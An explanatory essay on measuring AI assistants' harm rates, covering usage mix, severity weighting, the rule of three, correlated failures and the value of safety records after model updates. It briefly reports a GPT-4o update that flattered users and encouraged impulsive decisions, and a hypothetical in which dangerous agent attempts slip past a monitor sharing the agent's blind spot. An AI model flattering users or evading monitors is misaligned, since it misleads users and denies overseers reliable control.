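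Anthropic's figures show a similar shift over a much shorter time. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Economic Index, compares Claude conversations in November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November and 19% in February. Computer and mathematical tasks were still the largest group, at 35%.

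The mix also changes within a week. In the June edition, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, a difference twice as large as the change between November and February. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A fixed mix should therefore come from a whole year of use rather than one week.

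Comparing companies also requires a common mix of uses. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude both had one harmful event per 100,000 technical requests and five per 100,000 of everything else. With 35% technical use, Claude would have an overall rate of 3.6 per 100,000. ChatGPT, with 4.6%, would have a rate of 4.8 and would look a third more dangerous. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts messages and sorts them by topic, while Anthropic counts conversations and sorts them by occupational task. Calculating a rate per conversation requires shares of conversations, and nobody can convert shares of messages into those without knowing how long the conversations are in each category.

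Revisions to usage data can also make comparisons misleading. OpenAI's original usage study, published in September 2025, found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work by June 2025. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October 2026 release recalculated the earlier months from a larger sample and put the non-work share at 67.8% for September 2026. Someone who took one number from each edition would conclude that the non-work share had fallen, but the revised series shows it rising over the whole period.

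Researchers who want different categories mostly can't make their own. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of real use and Anthropic collected the data for them. A similar arrangement could let a safety regulator ask for the share of conversations about children's medicines, which no published table gives.

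### Uses with no earlier rate

A use that didn't exist in year 1 has a share of zero in year 1's mix, so a rate standardised to that mix excludes it, however dangerous it is. Standardising to the later mix doesn't help, because the new use has no year 1 rate to compare with.

Statisticians who compile price indices have the same difficulty with new goods, such as the first smartphones, which have no earlier price for comparison. A common solution is chaining, in which they compare each year with the next using only the goods sold in both years, then multiply the yearly changes together.

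When people start using an assistant for something harmful, a chained index can make the assistant look safer than before, even though its overall rate of harm has risen. Suppose that in year 3 people start letting the assistant make payments. Payments make up 5% of use and have 50 harmful events per 100,000, while coding and health advice keep their rates and share the other 95% in the same proportions as before. The overall rate rises from 5.36 to 7.59, but the chained index doesn't change, because it compares only coding and health advice. If the rate of harmful events in payments halves in year 4 and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to 6.34 and the chained index falls by 16%. The index is then lower than in year 2, although the overall rate is higher, because the index includes the improvement in payments but not the harm added when they were introduced.

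It would be better to publish the new use's rate and share separately from the start. Readers could then see that payments contributed 2.5 of the 7.59 in year 3.

Completely new uses may be fairly rare. Anthropic found that almost every task in its February sample had appeared in an earlier one. But it sorts tasks into categories from a US government list of job tasks, so a new use of AI may be counted under an existing one. An existing use can also change enough for its old rate to be of little use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests grew to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. A rate for misleading images made with the previous tool would be a poor baseline for the new one.

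### Risky uses inside a broad category

Standardisation corrects only for changes in each category's share of use, and a broad category can hide very different risks. OpenAI's "practical guidance" topic groups health questions with tutoring and advice on home repairs. Health questions also differ in risk. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care, and Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that nearly 2 million messages a week concern health insurance. A wrong answer about an insurance claim can be expensive, but it probably won't directly injure anyone.

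Suppose half of the health conversations in year 1 are about insurance, with 2 events per 100,000, and half are about symptoms and doses, with 38 per 100,000. The average is 20, as in the worked example. In year 2 both rates fall by a fifth, to 1.6 and 30.4, but conversations about symptoms and doses grow to three-quarters of health conversations, so the health rate rises to 23.2. Kitagawa's method, applied to the categories "coding" and "health", would count that rise as a rate effect, and the company would appear to have made its health advice worse.

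The same doubt applies to the check by Sharma and colleagues. Rates rose within the riskiest subjects, but the mix of questions within a subject may also have changed. Within relationships, for example, people may have moved from asking Claude about wedding presents to asking it about divorces. Splitting the categories further would help until they contained too few harmful events to give a stable rate.

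### Adding bad code to bad medical advice

The overall rate in the example gives the same weight to a bug that costs a programmer ten minutes and a dose that puts a child in hospital. Severity weighting multiplies each use's rate by a number for how bad its events are on average:

severity-weighted rate = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ

where sᵢ is that number. In year 1, if a coding event counts as 1 and a health event as 10, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 × 10 = 20.9.

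The choice of weights can reverse a trend. When the coding rate doubles and the health rate falls by a fifth, the unweighted rate with year 1's mix rises from 2.9 to 3.4. If a health event counts as 10 coding events, the rate instead falls from 20.9 to 17.8. The rate falls whenever a health event counts for more than 2.25 coding events. Most people would probably choose a weight well above that, so they could agree that things had improved without agreeing on an exact weight. A company can check whether a trend depends on the weights by repeating the calculation with several sets of them.

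Severity weighting assumes that enough small harms are as bad as one large one. If one serious medical error counts as much as 10 trivial bugs, an update that prevents one such error but causes 11 trivial bugs makes the assistant worse by this measure. Some people would reject that trade-off at any weight. Public health researchers accept a similar one when they measure illness in disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death to years lived in poor health, weighted by how bad the condition is. They can ask large numbers of people to compare conditions such as deafness and back pain, but there are no agreed weights for harms as different as a deleted database, a ruined friendship and a liver injury.

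It also assumes that the average event in each use stays equally bad. If coding assistants move from suggesting lines to running companies' servers, a weight of 1 for a coding event will soon be far too low. Grading each event separately avoids this, but each grade still needs a numerical weight. The four-level scale that Sharma and colleagues used ranks conversations but doesn't show how much worse one level is than the next. They found about five moderate cases of potentially distorted beliefs for every severe one, so moderate cases contribute more to the total than severe ones if a severe case counts as two moderate ones, but less if it counts as ten.

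Airlines mostly avoid the problem by reporting fatal accidents separately from all accidents. An AI provider could similarly report one rate for each level of severity and let readers decide how to weigh them.

### Estimating the total harm

The unadjusted overall rate is still the right one for estimating how many people an assistant harms. Suppose the assistant in the example was involved in 2,900 harmful events in 100 million conversations in year 1, and 16,080 in 300 million in year 2. The standardised rate of 2.32 per 100,000 conversations would give only 6,960 events for year 2, because it is based on a mix of conversations that people no longer had. A health ministry planning for the extra patients needs the larger figure.

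Sharma and colleagues make this kind of calculation when they apply their rate of 0.076% for severe potential to distort beliefs to an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which gives about 76,000 such conversations. The result depends on the 100 million conversations having the same mix of subjects as the Claude chats in the sample. If they included far less technical work, as ChatGPT conversations do, the total could be considerably higher.

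Kitagawa's method also works for totals. *Trends in the burden of sickle cell disorders in Sierra Leone, 1990–2023* splits a change in deaths into the effects of population growth, age structure and death rates within age groups. With the same method, growth in the assistant's use adds 8,260 events, the move towards health advice adds 6,840, and the lower rates subtract 1,920, for a net increase of 13,180.

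## Model updates, shared failures and how much use is enough

An accident rate is useful only if the assistant stays the same long enough for someone to measure the rate. How long that takes depends mostly on how rare the harmful event is. The calculation is simplest when the event hasn't happened yet.

### No events in three million conversations

Suppose an assistant has had n conversations without a particular kind of harm. Its true rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to turn up. If each conversation independently has a chance p of causing the harm, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

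(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3 million conversations without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is one per million conversations. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, but if it were above that limit, the chance of seeing no events in 3 million conversations would be less than 5%.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so more conversations are needed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives both versions for industrial software. To show that a safety function fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an operator needs 30,000 uses without a failure for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic to describe the limits of their WildChat sample. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations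 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample.

### Test miles and test hours

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

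Measuring the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need more miles because deaths would be rarer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance in the calculation. But it drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, and over many versions of its software.

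In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for software that controls aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has to be one in a billion, testers would expect to wait ten billion hours for the first failure. That is 1.14 million years for one copy of the software, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

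Reliability growth models might reduce the testing needed by predicting a repaired program's failure rate from how quickly earlier repairs lowered it. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But Butler and Finelli calculated that this program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Predictions from earlier repairs would be even less reliable for language models, because a new version can make some behaviours worse.

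These enormous times are for software that handles ten inputs a second. If a system had to handle only one input a month, and testers could try one every tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 16 days. Testers need to observe enough occasions for failure, and a popular assistant provides a great many. At 100 million conversations a day, the round number that Sharma and colleagues assumed, 3 million conversations take 43 minutes. A month without an event would put the upper limit on the rate at one per billion conversations.

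### Events that nobody notices

The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed the event if it had happened. Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect detection a condition of using such statistics, with every failure recorded and no false alarms. If a provider catches only a share q of the events, a clean record gives a weaker limit:

p ≈ 3/(n × q)

With 3 million conversations and a 1% chance of catching each event, the limit is 100 per million instead of one. For harms that happen after the user closes the chat, that chance may be even smaller, and usually nobody knows what it is.

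A provider can detect bad answers much better by grading conversations, but then only the graded conversations count. If it grades 10,000 of its 3 million conversations and finds no bad answers, the upper limit is 300 per million. So for fairly common events, a large provider usually has enough conversations, but it is harder to check them or learn what happened afterwards.

### Failures that come in batches

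The formula also treats each conversation as a separate trial. Suppose a shop's chatbot reads an outdated page about returns. A hundred customers who ask about returns may all get the same wrong answer, so their conversations provide little more evidence than one would. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping reduces the value of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

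Here m is the number of conversations in each group and ρ is the correlation between two conversations in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Three million conversations then provide as much information as about 504,000 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from one per million to about six per million.

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes rare failures cluster. If one conversation in a group of 100 fails, each of the other 99 has about a 5% chance of failing too, so a failed conversation is on average one of about six failures in its group.

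A record without failures can't show how large the correlation is, because there are no failures to check for clustering. An analyst has to estimate the correlation from more common failures or assume a value. Even a tiny correlation matters if the group is large enough. If all 3 million conversations depended on one piece of server software and had a correlation of just 0.00001, the design effect would be 31 and the limit would be 31 per million. More conversations on the same software would hardly lower that limit. Lin and colleagues point out that additional data improve an evaluation only when the data reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

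Everyone who uses a model is exposed to its faults. A fault that is always present poses no special problem for the calculation, since it affects the record and later use in the same way. The dangerous faults appear only under some shared condition, such as a new update or a faulty server, that the record may not include. Two such faults became public in 2025.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more flattering. The updated model could endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By OpenAI's account, the results of its usual tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for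 flattery. Millions of conversations without this problem before 25 April would not have helped anyone predict it.

The fault at Anthropic was less visible and lasted longer. From early August to early September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of some answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running the service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

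In its technical account of 17 September 2025, Anthropic reported that the routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The errors also came in batches, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have their next requests sent there too. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, or 40, go to the wrong server. That could mean one bad reply for each of 40 people, who might not notice, or 40 bad replies for one person, who loses a day's work.

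A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose 2% of answers normally contain an error, but 10% do on the wrong servers. The overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.06%. To be reasonably sure of detecting that change, Anthropic would have had to grade about 760,000 answers from before it and as many from after it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the error rate would rise to 3.3%, and about 2,500 answers from each period would be enough. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice to customers, credits users' detailed reports with helping to identify the bugs.

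### Many businesses on three companies' models

A fault at a provider can also affect businesses that have nothing else in common. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. Chatbots at an airline, a bank and a hospital may therefore all get worse in the same week.

For an insurer, whether losses happen together can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a large loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in a typical year and hardly ever more than 20. If all the businesses use one model and a single fault causes all the losses, it pays no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The rate per business is 1% a year in both cases. In the second case, the insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years, and could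 easily conclude that the risk was negligible.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to track how much of their business depends on each model provider. For now, they recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses that start with a failure at the provider, because insurers cannot yet price them.

### What an old record is worth after an update

Providers replace their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026, averaging about two months between versions.

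Two months is long enough to estimate a harm rate for ChatGPT as a whole. At 100 million conversations a day, each version would have about 6 billion conversations. But a use that makes up one conversation in 100,000 would have only 60,000, and even if none did harm, the upper limit on its harm rate would be 50 per million. A single deployment gets even less use. The doctors at Davis drafted 7,545 notes in two months. If none had harmed a patient, the upper limit would be about 400 per million.

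A business that rents a model can often stay on a specific dated version until the provider retires it. This avoids model updates, but the systems around the model can still change. Anthropic's bugs were in those systems, so a customer could have kept the same model and still got worse answers.

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much a system's past record counts after the system changes. They call software "proven in use" if its past operation provides enough evidence that it is reliable. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) compares the rules in several aviation standards. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a manufacturer that relies on past service has to identify every change made during that service and analyse whether the earlier record still applies. Under DO-278A,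 a related standard for ground systems, uncontrolled changes to the code may invalidate the record.

These standards let a manufacturer keep using an old record after a change if it can justify doing so, which is difficult in practice. Mutuel and colleagues developed a detailed series of questions for deciding whether a record is suitable, and most paths through the questions end with discarding the record.

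ED-153, a European standard for air traffic software, also requires at least a year of service, or 8,760 hours, without a failure at its second most critical level. It does not accept service history as evidence at the most critical level. By the rule of three, a year without a failure shows only that failures probably occur less than once in 2,920 hours, or about four months. That is useful supporting evidence but a poor basis for trusting software that must almost never fail.

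Nuclear authorities are equally strict. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a common position of experts from nine countries, accepts past operation as evidence only if the version, functions and range of inputs match those of the new installation. Even then, past operation counts only as a kind of test result and does not show that the design is good. The experts apply their positions to AI in nuclear plants as well. They also warn that a supplier may change a sensor's software without telling the buyer, so the plant needs its own way of detecting changes. Businesses that rent AI models may likewise not be told when the supplier changes the model.

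Ladkin and Littlewood explain why the inputs have to match so closely. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating record would usually leave that mode out, since maintenance isn't ordinary use. If a new customer's data occasionally include the same combination, the software will keep failing for that customer despite its excellent record.

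With ordinary code, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining can change weights throughout a language model, and nobody can reliably trace the effect on each kind of answer. Developers can instead run the old and new versions on the same conversations, as OpenAI does in its forecasts. This works well for common errors, but a rare harm will probably not appear in either version's answers.

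An old rate may reasonably carry over after a narrow change, such as a move to different hardware, if the use and the results of a replay have stayed the same. After a switch to a new model, the old rate is better treated as a first guess. Two of OpenAI's measured misbehaviour rates tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a cautious hospital might plan for three times the old rate until it has measured the new one. That margin is rough because it comes from two behaviours at one company, and other behaviours could change more.

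### Rare catastrophes

Some possible harms are so large that nobody could wait for several to happen. Trout and colleagues mention the collapse of critical infrastructure, loss of control of AI systems, and biological or nuclear harm. Even an enormous number of harmless conversations provides little evidence about these harms, because hardly any of those conversations could have led to one.

Years are a more sensible unit for a disaster that would affect a whole country. If there had been none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.75 disasters a year, which rules out almost nothing. Showing that the rate was below one per century would take 300 years without a disaster, and AI systems and their uses would have to stay the same throughout.

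General-purpose AI models are changing much faster than that. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Earlier models lacked this ability, so their record can't show how often it could cause harm.

Engineers sometimes estimate a very small probability by multiplying larger ones that they can measure. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one test case in 1,000. Multiplying gives one undetected attempt per million tasks. But suppose the monitor runs on the same model, and a blind spot they share causes a tenth of the dangerous attempts. The monitor will miss all of those, so the true rate will be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli found that even separately written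 programs could not be assumed to fail independently at very low failure rates. The nuclear task force does not allow claims of high reliability that depend on combining several low-reliability systems.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of software reliability can be scientifically justified. Insurers still have to plan for losses whose probability is too low to justify scientifically. Trout and colleagues recommend modelling catastrophe scenarios and sharing the largest losses through a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. The probabilities in such models would have to come largely from experts' judgements of how a catastrophe might unfold.
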